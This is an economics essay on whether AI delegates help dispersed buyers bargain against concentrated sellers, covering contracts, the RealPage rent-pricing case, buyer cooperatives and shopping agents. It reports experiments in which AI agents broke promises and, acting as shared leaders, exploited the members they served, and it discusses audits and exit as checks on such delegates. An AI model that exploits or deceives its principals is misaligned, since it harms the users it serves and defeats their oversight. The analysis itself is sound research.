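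Contracts work much better if only signers benefit. Tabarrok shows that signing is then the best choice whatever the quota. For example, buyers might pledge that once 10,000 of them have signed, they will switch to any seller that gives signers $2 off. Buyers who didn't sign would keep paying full price. But *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) finds that some people may still gain by staying out while others set up a members-only good, then negotiating access. To prevent this, the group has to commit to turning away latecomers, even when it would gain by letting them in.

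### Programs that read each other

Software agents might be able to make promises that people can't. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes *program equilibrium*, an idea Tennenholtz published in 2004. Each player submits a program to play on their behalf, and each program can read the others before it acts.

Suppose the four sellers each submit a program to set their price for one month. One such program charges the high price if the other three programs are exact copies of it, and the competitive price otherwise. If all four sellers submit this program, each earns its 50,000 dollars. A seller that submits a different program to undercut the rest gains nothing, because the other three programs detect the difference and charge the competitive price that same month. This works however impatient the sellers are, whereas the threat of a later price war works only if their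 discount factor is at least 0.75.

Requiring programs to be exact copies is fragile, since two that differ by a comma would fail to cooperate. Hadfield and Koh mention newer work in which agents predict each other's actions instead. The players also need proof that the code they read is the code that will run. Reading a language model's code reveals little about its behaviour, which depends on billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Short contracts written in ordinary code are therefore more practical than inspecting whole agents.

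Such a contract could solve the earlier problem of the 25-dollar good, even for 40,000 members. The code picks three members at random and requests 8.33 dollars from each. If any of them refuses, the offer lapses permanently. Each of the three gains 1.67 dollars by accepting and nothing by refusing, so all three accept. This works only if the organiser can't ask a fourth member after a refusal, and if the members don't expect anyone else to start a second collection.

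The number of payers then matters more than the size of the group. If each buyer will pay at most 60 dollars, a 2,000-dollar campaign needs at least 34 buyers. If each delegate has a 1 percent chance of failing to respond, the chance that all 34 respond is 71 percent. A 200,000-dollar campaign needs at least 3,334 buyers, and the chance that all of them respond is practically zero. Asking a few hundred extra buyers would allow for some failures, but the campaign would then no longer depend on any single buyer, so buyers would again have a reason to free-ride.

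With conditional contracts, selfish buyers with equal stakes could therefore fund up to a few thousand dollars, instead of the 60 dollars that is Olson's threshold for a buyer acting alone. This would help dispersed groups and make large cuts in the cost of a campaign more useful to them.

### What AI agents do with binding contracts

These schemes assume that delegates can negotiate sensible contracts and use them properly. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* with pairs of AI agents on a four-by-four board of coloured squares. Each move uses up a chip that matches the square's colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the neutral squares. An agent that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing.

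On 20 of the 80 boards, each agent could reach the goal without help. On another 20, each needed two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, only one agent needed help. Each of the six models from 2025 played against a copy of itself.

Without contracts, agents could promise to pay for each other's future moves, but they broke 32 percent of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the smaller of two Qwen models.

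In other games, the agents could first spend up to eight turns negotiating a binding contract, and they reached agreement 86 percent of the time. In one version, another AI model turned the agreement into code that listed who would provide chips for which squares, and the game transferred the chips automatically. This raised the agents' joint score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum.

| Boards on which each agent needs the other | Both agents reach the goal |
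|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in code | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |

Agents with contracts in ordinary language did worse than agents with no contract. These contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but not enough to get both agents to the goal. The agents still needed extra trades, but they proposed and accepted fewer of them, often explaining that they already had a contract.

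On boards where only one agent needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker agent's average score by 68 percent and made no significant difference to the stronger one's. The stronger agents often accepted an equal split of squares, so they may have failed to use their position, and the result may be less encouraging for dispersed principals than it looks. When agents negotiated over points instead, the contracts were much more lopsided, and stronger agents that made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

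The experiment shows that binding code can replace trust between two parties, but it can't test whether contracts overcome free-riding, because with two agents neither can leave the work to a third. Paltseva and Ellingsen find in *Confining the Coase Theorem* that bargaining between two players is always efficient in their model, and that voluntary participation causes inefficiency only when there are more than two players.

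### Which side was held back more

The ordinary time and expense of bargaining hold the buyers back far more than the sellers. Four sellers form 6 pairs and could settle their business in one meeting, while 40,000 buyers form about 800 million pairs. Delegates that only made communication easier would therefore help the buyers more, especially in arranging discounts for members and funding campaigns that cost no more than a few thousand dollars.

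Enforceable promises, by contrast, could prevent secret undercutting. Under competition law, courts generally would not uphold a contract between the sellers against it, but code could enforce one. An undercutting seller would make almost 200,000 dollars in a month instead of 50,000, so if each seller put 150,000 dollars into an escrow account and would forfeit it by undercutting, none would have a reason to undercut. If the four sellers had been undercutting one another, they could restore the full overcharge by all signing such an agreement.

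The same technology would probably help the sellers more than the buyers if both could use it freely. A conditional contract is most reliable when it needs few signatures and each signer has a lot to lose, and the sellers meet both conditions. Competition authorities can change that result by forbidding four firms to sign such a contract while allowing thousands of customers to sign theirs.

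## When one delegate serves many principals

The four sellers need a contract against undercutting only because each sets its own price. If they shared a single delegate, it would set all four prices in one decision, leaving little for the contract to enforce.

Suppose one delegate sets the price for all four sellers and aims for the highest total profit. It keeps the overcharge at 5 dollars a month, because a price cut by one seller would take money from the other three, which it also serves. The overcharge no longer depends on the sellers' patience. The delegate also knows all four prices, so it never mistakes a bad month for cheating.

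If the same delegate instead maximised each seller's profit separately, taking the other three prices as given, it would keep undercutting on behalf of one client after another until all four reached the competitive price. So sharing a delegate makes coordination easy but does not guarantee it. The result depends on what the delegate maximises and on whether it uses one client's information when it decides for another.

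A shared delegate could also help the buyers by moving all 40,000 subscriptions to whichever seller offered the lowest price. No buyer would have to wonder whether the others would switch.

Members can still overrule the delegate or leave. If a seller can freely override the delegate's price, it is again tempted to undercut the others. But a delegate that processes every sale would detect this immediately, which removes the secrecy that Stigler thought made discounts so dangerous to a price agreement. For buyers, the bigger problem is that those who never join still benefit from a legal price cap that the members pay for. A shared delegate gives them no reason to join, since it only prevents defection among members.

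### Copies that choose alike

If each of the 40,000 buyers runs a separate copy of the same model, they don't share a delegate, because no copy controls the others or has information about their actions. The copies may still make similar choices, which researchers call *algorithmic monoculture*.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar these choices are. People and 16 language models answered open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and others were rewarded for giving a different one. When rewarded for matching, two copies of the same model agreed 72 percent of the time on average, compared with 31 percent for two people. When rewarded for differing, the copies still agreed 27 percent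 of the time, compared with 4 percent for people.

These figures are for pairs, but they also limit how many copies in a crowd can give the same answer. If two independent copies agree on a question 72 percent of the time, then between 72 and 85 percent of all copies must give the most popular answer. At 31 percent agreement, the range is 31 to 56 percent. So if 40,000 buyers wanted to choose the same seller and couldn't communicate, copies of one model with 72 percent agreement might bring at least 28,800 of them together.

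The resemblance hurts principals when they need to do different things. Ballestero and colleagues describe two firms that screen the same job applicants, each using an AI agent that can focus on either CVs or cover letters. If the agents focus on different documents, 73 percent of each firm's hires are highly productive. If they choose the same document, they make the same mistakes and the figure falls to 69 percent. Pairing different models made agreement less common in all three versions of the experiment, which helps in cases like this one but hurts when principals need to make the same choice.

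Monoculture does little to prevent free-riding. If the buyers all instruct copies of one model to save them money, the copies may well make the same choice, but it will be to withhold the 5 dollars. An agent might still contribute if it reasoned that its copies would do whatever it did. Ballestero and colleagues didn't test contributions, but telling some models that their partner was an identical copy had little effect on the results.

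Sellers that use copies of the same model may still fail to keep prices high. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two copies of one model charged well above the competitive price, but five copies failed to sustain collusion. A common controller wouldn't have had that difficulty, because it would have set all five prices itself.

The distinction also matters in law. Four sellers who happen to buy the same model haven't necessarily agreed to anything, but they are much closer to a cartel if they give a vendor their private sales figures and let it recommend all their prices. US authorities have spent several years arguing that landlords did something similar.

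### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage is the largest US provider of software that calculates apartment rents. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, used confidential data from competing landlords. The data covered rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and much of it came directly from the software that landlords used to run their buildings. RealPage's models predicted supply and demand from this data, and the products then recommended a rent for each floor plan and a price for each apartment.

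This gave the vendor the information that a large group of sellers usually lacks. A landlord can advertise one rent and quietly accept another, but the signed lease records what the tenant pays.

The Justice Department also objected to the design of RealPage's products. The software wouldn't recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' rents, but it could go above the corresponding ceiling. Another rule raised the recommended rent when a floor plan reached its target occupancy. Landlords could set the software to accept recommendations automatically. They also met at RealPage events where, according to the complaint, they discussed pricing strategies. The complaint quotes the phrase "a rising tide rises all ships" as evidence that RealPage and the landlords understood what the software would do.

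Landlords could reject RealPage's recommendations, so it was not a common controller in the full sense. But a recommendation can coordinate people who are free to ignore it, particularly if it arrives every day and accepting it takes no effort. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle, one of the largest US apartment managers, describes the company reviewing RealPage's recommendations daily and using them to set rents.

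The case matters here because it involved so many landlords. Renters' lawsuits named about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. In the earlier example with uncertain demand, 20 sellers were already too many to hold up a price by threatening price wars. A vendor that sees everyone's leases and recommends everyone's rents needs those threats less, so it could give a fairly dispersed group some of the advantages of a concentrated one.

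In a 2024 paper, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that rents rose more in booms and fell more in busts in buildings with pricing software than in other buildings, which is what better forecasting would produce. They also found evidence of coordination, which they estimated added about 25 dollars a month to the average rent in buildings with the software. The White House Council of Economic Advisers later put the cost to renters at about 70 dollars a month per affected apartment, or 3.8 billion dollars in total in 2023. Neither estimate is evidence about AI agents that negotiate on their own, and both depend on models of what landlords would have charged otherwise. The gap between them shows how uncertain the effect is.

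### What the lawsuits changed

A 2022 ProPublica investigation drew public attention to the software, and renters soon began to sue. The Justice Department and eight states sued in August 2024. Multifamily Dive reports that they added six management companies as defendants in January 2025 and that most have since settled. RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and it paid no damages (Rico, 2025, *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*).

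The settlement lets RealPage keep serving competing landlords but restricts what it can carry from one to another:

- **Setting rents:** The software can use a landlord's own data and public data, but not competitors' confidential data. There are narrow exceptions, such as borrowing records from another metropolitan area for a building with less than two years of its own.
- **Training models:** Confidential data must be at least 12 months old and can't come from active leases. New models can't use it to pick out local, state or regional effects.
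- **Software features:** Limits on rent cuts must match the limits on rent increases. Each landlord chooses its own settings for automatic acceptance, and RealPage can't penalise or obstruct landlords that reject a recommendation.
- **Oversight:** A monitor will check compliance for three years at RealPage's expense, and the government can inspect the software's code. The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

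The terms the Justice Department proposed for Pinnacle in September 2026 go further in some ways. They bar Pinnacle from using another company's pricing software if the vendor trained its algorithm on other landlords' data, however old. They also bar Pinnacle from agreeing with a competitor to use a particular product, so they restrict the choice of a shared delegate as well as the data that passes through it.

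Keppo and colleagues say their experiments support the theory behind the RealPage case, because prices were much lower when one of two AI sellers had less access to its rival's past prices. But that experiment gave the sellers unequal access, while the settlement leaves all landlords with equal access to publicly advertised rents. Lee's four AI sellers often kept prices high when they could see little more than each other's posted prices. Restricting confidential data may work better against the software RealPage sold in the past than against more capable agents that can infer a lot from public listings.

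Some claims remain open. RealPage argued that its deal with the Justice Department left the states with nothing to pursue, but the states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Several landlords have paid to settle with states. Greystar, which manages over 820,000 apartments, agreed to pay $7 million to nine states, Courthouse News reports, and MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) describes a $7 million settlement with LivCor.

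The renters got much more from their own lawsuit. Strupp's (2026) *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved the settlements, in a filing dated October 15, 2026. The official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists the fund at $359,925,000. It covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies deny wrongdoing.

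A class action like this is a kind of shared delegate for a dispersed group. The same lawyers act for every renter in the class, and US courts generally include everyone who doesn't opt out, so renters don't have to find one another or volunteer. But these lawyers could act only after the harm had occurred, while the landlords' shared delegate worked every day. The fund is less than a tenth of what the Council of Economic Advisers thought renters had overpaid in 2023 alone, and it arrives eight years after the start of the period it covers.

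### How large a group can trust its delegate

Members of a group that shares a delegate also have to worry about what the delegate does to them. An October 2026 paper by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues sets out this problem in a simple model. People can act alone or join a group under a leader who decides for all of them. All members, including the leader, split the group's fixed running cost equally. Every member except the leader is also worse off for giving up control.

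In their main example, the running cost is 1 per round and the loss of control costs 0.6. Someone acting alone pays the full 1. An ordinary member of a group of *m* people pays 1/*m* + 0.6, so joining is worthwhile if

1/*m* + 0.6 ≤ 1,

which means that *m* must be at least 2.5. The smallest worthwhile group therefore has three members. Each ordinary member of a group of three saves about 0.07 a round, while in a group of seven the saving is about 0.26. As long as the leader is honest, a larger group is better for everyone.

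But the leader can also exploit a member, which moves 0.4 a round from that member to the leader. Members can leave only every five rounds, and the discount factor is 0.99. Over five rounds, exploiting one member is worth

0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) ≈ 1.96.

If the exploited member then leaves for good, the leader's share of the running cost rises from 1/*m* to 1/(*m* − 1). The difference is 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) a round. The loss starts after five rounds and continues indefinitely, so its present value is

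0.99⁵/(1 − 0.99) × 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) ≈ 95.1/(*m*(*m* − 1)).

In a group of seven, the leader would lose about 2.26 by exploiting someone, more than the 1.96 it would gain. In a group of eight, it would lose only 1.70. So the threat of one member leaving restrains the leader only in groups of up to seven. Larger groups can still form, but their members need some other protection.

The table shows how the two limits move when one feature of the example changes.

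| Change | Smallest worthwhile group | Largest group in which one exit deters exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 |
| Members can leave after every round | 3 | 16 |
| Members can leave only every 20 rounds | 3 | 3 |
| Exploited members leave half the time | 3 | 5 |
| Exploiting a member is worth 0.2 | 3 | 10 |
| Losing control costs 0.8 | 5 | 7 |

Easier exit makes the biggest difference. If members can leave after every round, the leader gains only 0.4 from exploiting a member before that member can leave. In a group of 16, losing the member reduces the leader's payoff by 99/(16 × 15), or about 0.41, which is just enough to deter exploitation. In a group of 17, the loss is only 0.36, which is too small. AI delegates might make switching this easy for ordinary users, unless vendors make it hard for them to move their records.

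At these values, four sellers could share one delegate, and their ability to leave would be enough to keep it honest. The 40,000 buyers would need at least 5,715 delegates if each served up to seven buyers, or 2,500 if each served up to 16. These delegates would then have to cooperate with one another, so the buyers would face a smaller version of their original problem.

The limits depend heavily on how the leader benefits from having members. Suppose the buyers' association costs 20,000 dollars a month to run, and its leader pays the same 50-cent share as everyone else. If one of the 40,000 members left, the leader's share would rise by about a thousandth of a cent a month. At 10 percent annual interest, that is worth about 0.15 cents today, so the leader would gain by stealing even one cent from a member who then left. A commercial vendor that earned a profit of 50 cents a month from each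 subscriber would lose about 60 dollars in today's money when one left, whether it had 40 subscribers or 40,000. The upper limit in the model therefore applies to leaders who value members mainly for sharing costs, and much less to businesses that earn something from each one. But if a subscriber has only a 1 percent chance of noticing theft and leaving, even a vendor could gain by taking up to about 60 cents at a time.

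### What 30 agents did with their leaders

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested the model with groups of 30 AI agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They ran five pairs of simulations. In one simulation from each pair, all 30 agents started under a single leader chosen at random. In the other, they started alone and could decide whether to join a volunteer leader. Exploited members had to leave at the next opportunity, which came every five rounds, but they might be able to return later.

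Groups kept forming, growing and breaking up. In 117 of the 200 five-round periods, at least two groups were within the model's range of three to seven members, but some groups grew to 14. After the first period, leaders exploited ordinary members 53 percent of the time in the simulations that began with a single leader and 42 percent of the time in the others.

Leaders took most of the gains from sharing costs. Where authority began centralised, they captured 104 percent, so the other members did slightly worse overall than they would have done alone. Where it didn't, leaders captured 92 percent. By comparison, an honest leader of a group of seven would get about 36 percent, because it shares the running cost without giving up control. Competition between leaders seems to have helped members a little, but left them with only 8 percent of the gains. The difference between the two starting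 points is only suggestive, because it comes from five pairs of simulations.

Guaranteed exit didn't protect members because leaders could replace those who left. In the model, a member who leaves is gone for good, but in the simulations an agent that had just left might return or another might take its place. Real vendors are likely to pose the same problem, since a company that gains customers as fast as it loses them has less to fear from treating some of them badly.

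The researchers also showed a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the situations that Luna agents had faced. Both models nearly always volunteered to lead. But in 1,988 matched decisions about exploitation, Sol chose to exploit additional members 41.8 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for Luna. When only Sol chose to exploit, Luna's written explanations mostly concerned the higher costs that would follow if members left, while Sol's mostly concerned how soon the leader could replace them. Sol may have understood the simulation better. These explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions, and Sol never faced the consequences of its own choices. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that a more capable shared delegate will treat its members better. Because the agents had instructions to maximise their own payoffs, the comparison is weaker evidence about a delegate that a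 vendor has trained to serve its users.

### Walking out, auditing and voting

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues mention that collective exit, audits and other mechanisms could keep leaders honest in larger groups. Their example can show roughly how much each would help.

Suppose all members leave for good whenever the leader exploits any of them. The leader then has to cover the whole running cost, and may as well exploit everyone before they go. Even so, the leader does better by staying honest in groups of up to 48 members if they can leave every five rounds, and up to 247 if they can leave every round. But in a group of 30, each member whom the leader has treated well would give up a saving of about 0.37 a round to punish the leader for harming someone else, so members might prefer to stay and let others do the punishing. Their delegates could get around this by promising in advance to leave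 together, but they would also need a reliable way to tell exploitation from an honest mistake, because a false alarm could destroy the group.

An audit can deter exploitation in a group of any size if it leads to a penalty. If an auditor had a 10 percent chance of catching a leader who exploited one member for five rounds, a penalty of about 20 would deter the leader, whether the group had 7 members or 40,000. Large groups have an advantage because they can split the auditor's fee among more people. Detection without punishment helps much less, because the limits are still 7 and 16 if exploitation is always detected but the victim's only response is to leave. The RealPage settlement includes a version of an audit backed by penalties, in which RealPage pays for the monitor and a court can punish violations. It protects renters from the landlords' vendor, but members could demand similar terms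 for themselves.

A leader who loses an election becomes an ordinary member and incurs the 0.6 penalty for lost control, which adds up to about 57 over the rest of the game. That is almost 30 times what it gains from exploiting one member, so even a 4 percent chance of removal would deter it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Hamman, Weber and Woon in which people voluntarily delegated decisions about a collective good to elected members and could replace those who performed badly. However, a leader needs only a majority, so in a group of 40,000 it could exploit almost half the members and keep winning by treating the rest well. Voters also have little reason to investigate when one vote is so unlikely to decide the result. Human purchasing cooperatives have long had to deal with these weaknesses.

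### Who can afford to check

For a principal with a large stake, checking on a shared delegate costs less relative to what it might lose. Suppose that a delegate secretly keeps 5 percent of each client's gain and that an audit costing 20,000 dollars a year would stop it. Each of the four sellers would lose 30,000 dollars a year, so any one of them would pay for the audit alone. Each buyer would lose only 3 dollars, so none would pay for it, even though the buyers together would lose 120,000 dollars, six times the cost of the audit. Oversight is therefore another collective good, and Olson's theory applies to it as it does to the original campaign.

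Large principals can also threaten to leave more credibly. If four sellers split the cost of a delegate equally and one leaves, the others' shares rise from a quarter to a third, so each has a good reason to keep the others satisfied. A large firm can negotiate its own contract or build a replacement. Pinnacle, for example, has its own pricing software. A household that dislikes its delegate can usually only switch to another vendor's.

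Cheaper AI could help the buyers more with oversight than with most of their other problems. A buyer losing 3 dollars a year would gain from a personal checking agent that stopped the theft for 1 dollar, without waiting for anyone else to contribute. The checker should probably run on a different model from the delegate, since Ballestero and colleagues cite research showing that language models often give the same answer when they are wrong. It would also need other members' bills, because one buyer's bill doesn't show whether the delegate got a better price for somebody else.

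## Buyer cooperatives and other purchasing groups

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that a powerful seller tends to provoke its customers into organising, because they can gain by bargaining down its high prices. He called the result *countervailing power*. One of his examples was Sears, Roebuck, a retail chain that bought tyres from Goodyear for 29 to 40 percent less than the going price. George Stigler objected two years later that Galbraith hadn't explained why two powerful sides would get rid of monopoly profits instead of dividing them.

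Sears was one large firm, so its success doesn't explain how 40,000 separate buyers, each with 60 dollars a year at stake, could do the same. Galbraith recognised that farmers and many workers had needed government help to build any power. Several of the most successful purchasing groups had such help too.

### Why customers own some firms

In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann examined why customers own some firms and not others. He compared the risk that customers pay too much when they deal with a firm as outsiders, especially if it has a local monopoly, with the burdens they take on as owners, who have to supervise managers, bear losses and agree on what the firm should do. Customers tend to own a firm when the risk of overpaying is high and the burdens of ownership are light.

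Hansmann thought that reaching agreement was often the largest cost of ownership, so customer-owned firms do best when their members want much the same thing. It also helps if members buy the same goods year after year, because they have time to learn how well the firm is run. Farm-supply cooperatives meet both conditions, because neighbouring farmers buy similar fertiliser, feed and fuel every season. Shoppers rarely own their supermarket, because they want different things and can easily shop elsewhere.

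Rural electric cooperatives in the United States are the most striking case. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private utilities saw little profit in running lines to scattered houses. The federal government began offering low-interest loans for rural lines, and farmers formed cooperatives to borrow the money. Twenty years later more than nine farms in ten had power. The loans explain much of that increase, but Hansmann also pointed out that rural customers used electricity in similar ways and seldom moved, while a city utility served factories, shops and flats with conflicting interests. Free-riding was also limited, because a household had to join to get a line.

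### Collective switching in Britain

A purchasing group doesn't have to own anything. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem (2019), ran five randomised trials of *collective switching*, in which a negotiator obtains a special tariff for many households. The participants had all been on their supplier's default tariff, usually an expensive one, for at least three years.

Each household received three letters. They stated how much the household could save, offered a tariff not open to the public, and gave contact details for energyhelpline, a price comparison service that already had the household's usage data. The second and third trials included another group, whose letters offered the same help without the special tariff.

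| Trial | Switched with no letters | Switched with letters but no special tariff | Switched with letters and special tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.6% | Not tested | 26.9% |
| Second | 3.5% | 17.5% | 24% |
| Third | 4.5% | 24.5% | 29.5% |

The 26.9 percent figure is for letters with the supplier's branding, while letters with Ofgem's branding persuaded only 15 percent. According to Ofgem's *Eight times as many people get a better deal*, households that switched in the first trial saved about 300 pounds on average. That is roughly 60 pounds per household contacted, after allowing for those that would have switched anyway. Data errors forced Ofgem to drop almost 30 percent of the second trial's participants, but the third trial ran as planned and had similar results.

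Most of the effect came from making switching easy. Letters without the special tariff accounted for 14 points of the 20.5-percentage-point rise in switching in the second trial, and 20 points of the 25-point rise in the third. Households could usually have found a cheaper tariff than the special one, yet about 70 percent of those who switched in the second trial chose it. They seem to have valued a simple recommendation from a trusted source more than saving a few more pounds.

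An AI delegate could give each household this kind of help without any collective bargaining, and it might keep doing so. Utility Week reports that 63 percent of the households that switched in the first trial switched again within 17 months, 30 points more than among households that hadn't switched in the trial. Over a third of the original switchers did not switch again. A delegate wouldn't need another reminder letter, but it would need the household's usage data, which the suppliers in these trials handed over because Ofgem had the power to make them take part.

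### Towns that buy electricity for their residents

About a quarter of the households in the British trials said yes. In parts of the United States, a town can instead choose an electricity supplier for all its residents and let them opt out, an arrangement called *community choice aggregation*.

Illinois households could choose their own electricity supplier from 2002, but *The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand* (Deryugina, MacKay and Reif, 2020) reports that only 234 had done so by 2009, compared with 71,000 business customers. The state then allowed towns to negotiate for everyone if residents approved the plan in a referendum. In the area served by the utility ComEd, 289 communities did so during the study period. Local newspapers reported that between 3 and 10 percent of customers opted out.

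If 40,000 buyers responded as the British households did to the special tariff in the second trial, about 9,600 would join. At the Illinois opt-out rates, between 36,000 and 38,800 would stay in. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the default, because Ofgem picked customers who had ignored the market for years, but a difference that large is hard to explain without the default. Illinois Power Agency documents describe aggregation as a way to avoid the cost of enrolling households one at a time.

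Deryugina and colleagues compared each community with five others that had similar electricity use but hadn't approved aggregation. Within a year of the referendum, prices had fallen by 24 percent relative to the comparison communities. The savings came largely from good timing rather than countervailing power. A boom in shale gas had made electricity cheaper, while ComEd was stuck with an expensive long-term contract. The law also required ComEd to sell electricity at cost, so there was no monopoly profit for the towns to win back.

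Much of the advantage disappeared when ComEd's contract expired. Chicago left aggregation in 2015 and returned about 750,000 households to the utility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public energy programs save customers money* (2017). The Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, warns that some towns' rates are now higher than the utility's. Residents can leave without a fee, but inertia can keep them enrolled even after the deal turns bad.

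Massachusetts provides a longer-lasting comparison of buying alone and buying together. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Competitive Electric Supply* reports that households that chose a competing supplier individually paid 738.7 million dollars more over ten years than the utility's basic service would have cost. They lost money in nine of the ten years, and low-income households lost more on average. Yet researchers at UMass Amherst found that nearly 80 percent of the state's municipal programmes cost less than basic service. The two studies measure different things over different periods, so they don't show how much households would have saved by joining a town's programme. They do suggest that the freedom to choose a supplier is of little use to people who have no time to compare contracts. An AI delegate working for a single household could also solve that problem.

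### How a bloc of customers tempts a seller

A purchasing group gains bargaining power when its negotiator can take customers away from a seller. Suppose 8,000 of the 40,000 buyers, 2,000 from each seller, let one negotiator choose their supplier. Each seller makes 50,000 dollars a month from the overcharge. A seller that won the group by offering members 2 dollars off would make 3 dollars from each of the 8,000 members and 5 dollars from each of its 8,000 other customers, for a total of 64,000 dollars. The three sellers that lost the group would make only 40,000 dollars each, which gives them a reason to outbid the winner. Competition for the group could push the discount to 5 dollars, the full overcharge.

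The sellers could also all refuse to bid. If they are as patient as the earlier calculations assumed, the threat of a price war could keep four of them from bidding even when the group offers a three-year contract covering every buyer. But a new supplier has no overcharge to lose. It would gain 24,000 dollars a month by serving the group at 2 dollars off, whatever the other four did. The companies that bid for the Illinois towns' business were in this position, because they were trying to take it from an established utility.

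Delegates could strengthen the group's bargaining position by carrying out a switch as soon as the negotiator agreed a deal, which would make the threat to leave more believable. But they might also weaken it by leaving the group as soon as a better offer appeared. A supplier that bids for a town can expect most residents to stay for the length of the contract because they won't get round to leaving. If every resident had a delegate that checked prices daily, the supplier could no longer rely on that, and it might offer a smaller discount unless members committed to staying.

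### When sellers pay the hospitals' negotiator

American hospitals buy many of their supplies through *group purchasing organisations*, which negotiate contracts with manufacturers for their members. The evidence that these groups work well is weak, even though hospitals are much larger than households and buy the same gloves, needles and drugs all year.

In a small pilot study, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, found that the groups' prices were often higher than those hospitals negotiated directly (*Group Purchasing Organizations*, 2002). *GAO Weighs in on Group Purchasing Organizations' Value to Hospitals* (2010) reports that the agency could find only one peer-reviewed study from the previous five years on whether the groups saved money. That study surveyed hospital purchasing managers, most of whom believed that the groups did.

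One reason for doubt is that the sellers pay the negotiator. Mondaq's *GAO Examines Hospital Reporting Of GPO Fees* (2014) reports that five large groups collected $2.3 billion in fees from vendors in 2012. JD Supra's *GAO Takes Aim at GPOs* notes that such payments would count as illegal kickbacks if the law didn't exempt them.

Suppose a vendor pays the group 3 percent of its sales. If the group negotiates a price down from 100 dollars to 90, the hospital saves 10 dollars and the group loses 30 cents in fees. If the hospital instead paid the group 3 percent of its savings, the same price cut would earn the group 30 cents. Competition between groups can offset the lost fees under the first arrangement, because a group that gets lower prices may attract more hospitals. In this example, the group's total fees would rise if the lower price increased the quantity sold through its contracts by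 more than about 11 percent. GAO found that experts disagreed about which effect was stronger and that there was little evidence to settle the question.

The same conflict could arise with AI delegates. A shopping agent that is free to use and takes a commission from shops has the same incentive as the hospital group to tolerate high prices. *Consumer Agents* (2026) raises the possibility of giving some of these agents a fiduciary duty (a legal obligation to put the client's interests first), because people may trust them too much or be unable to judge their performance.

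### Group-buying websites

Around 2000, several websites tried to organise ordinary shoppers without government help. The best known, Mercata, lowered the price of a product as more people ordered it. Mercata closed in early 2001. It had to assemble a new group for every camera or vacuum cleaner, shoppers had to wait to find out what they would pay, and a few hundred orders gave it much less leverage than a retailer that bought thousands.

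Groupon, founded in 2008, lasted much longer. Its early offers took effect only if enough people signed up, much like the threshold pledges described earlier. But Groupon worked mainly for the restaurants and salons that wanted new customers. They decided what to offer, and Groupon kept a large share of what customers paid. Its users couldn't threaten to stop buying from these businesses as a bloc, because most of them weren't regular customers. Brejlová reports in *Americký Groupon bude pod taktovkou Čechů prodávat přes AI agenty* that Groupon is now opening its offers to AI agents.

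### AI agents that haggle one at a time

The consumer agents that attracted attention in 2025 and 2026 mostly bargain for one person at a time. Fortune's *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle down* (2025) describes a CarEdge agent that contacts car dealers for a buyer. CarEdge says that customers have used it more than 10,000 times and that it saves them over $1,000 on average. Its users benefit from pooled data on hundreds of thousands of earlier sales, but each still negotiates as a single customer.

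Separate haggling can also burden the seller. In November 2026 a Chinese shop asked customers to stop repeatedly using Alibaba's Qwen to bargain for discounts, because the requests were overloading its customer service, according to Radar Digital's *Chinese store calls for end to repetitive negotiations with Qwen AI*. A single negotiation for all those customers would have saved the shop trouble, so it might have offered a discount in return. *How Bot-to-Bot Commerce is Rewriting the Rules of Retail*, by the consultancy BDO, predicts that agents will pool shoppers' orders in this way, but this is a forecast, not a description of an existing market.

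A widely used agent could overcome the problem that made Mercata fail. Agranat and Gal (2025) point out in *Fueling Concentration* that such an agent already has many users and can combine their purchases across different products. An agent that buys torches for some people and tomatoes for others could use both sets of orders to bargain with a supermarket that sells both, so its users wouldn't have to want the same product.

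An agent could also pool its users' purchases by default, which would be the nearest private equivalent to the Illinois system. But a town in Illinois had to hold a public meeting and win a referendum before enrolling anyone, whereas a company could bury the same decision in its terms of service. Agranat and Gal also expect larger agents to get better prices and therefore attract still more users, until a few dominate the market. The buyers' own agent could then keep more of the savings they had gained by pooling against the four sellers.

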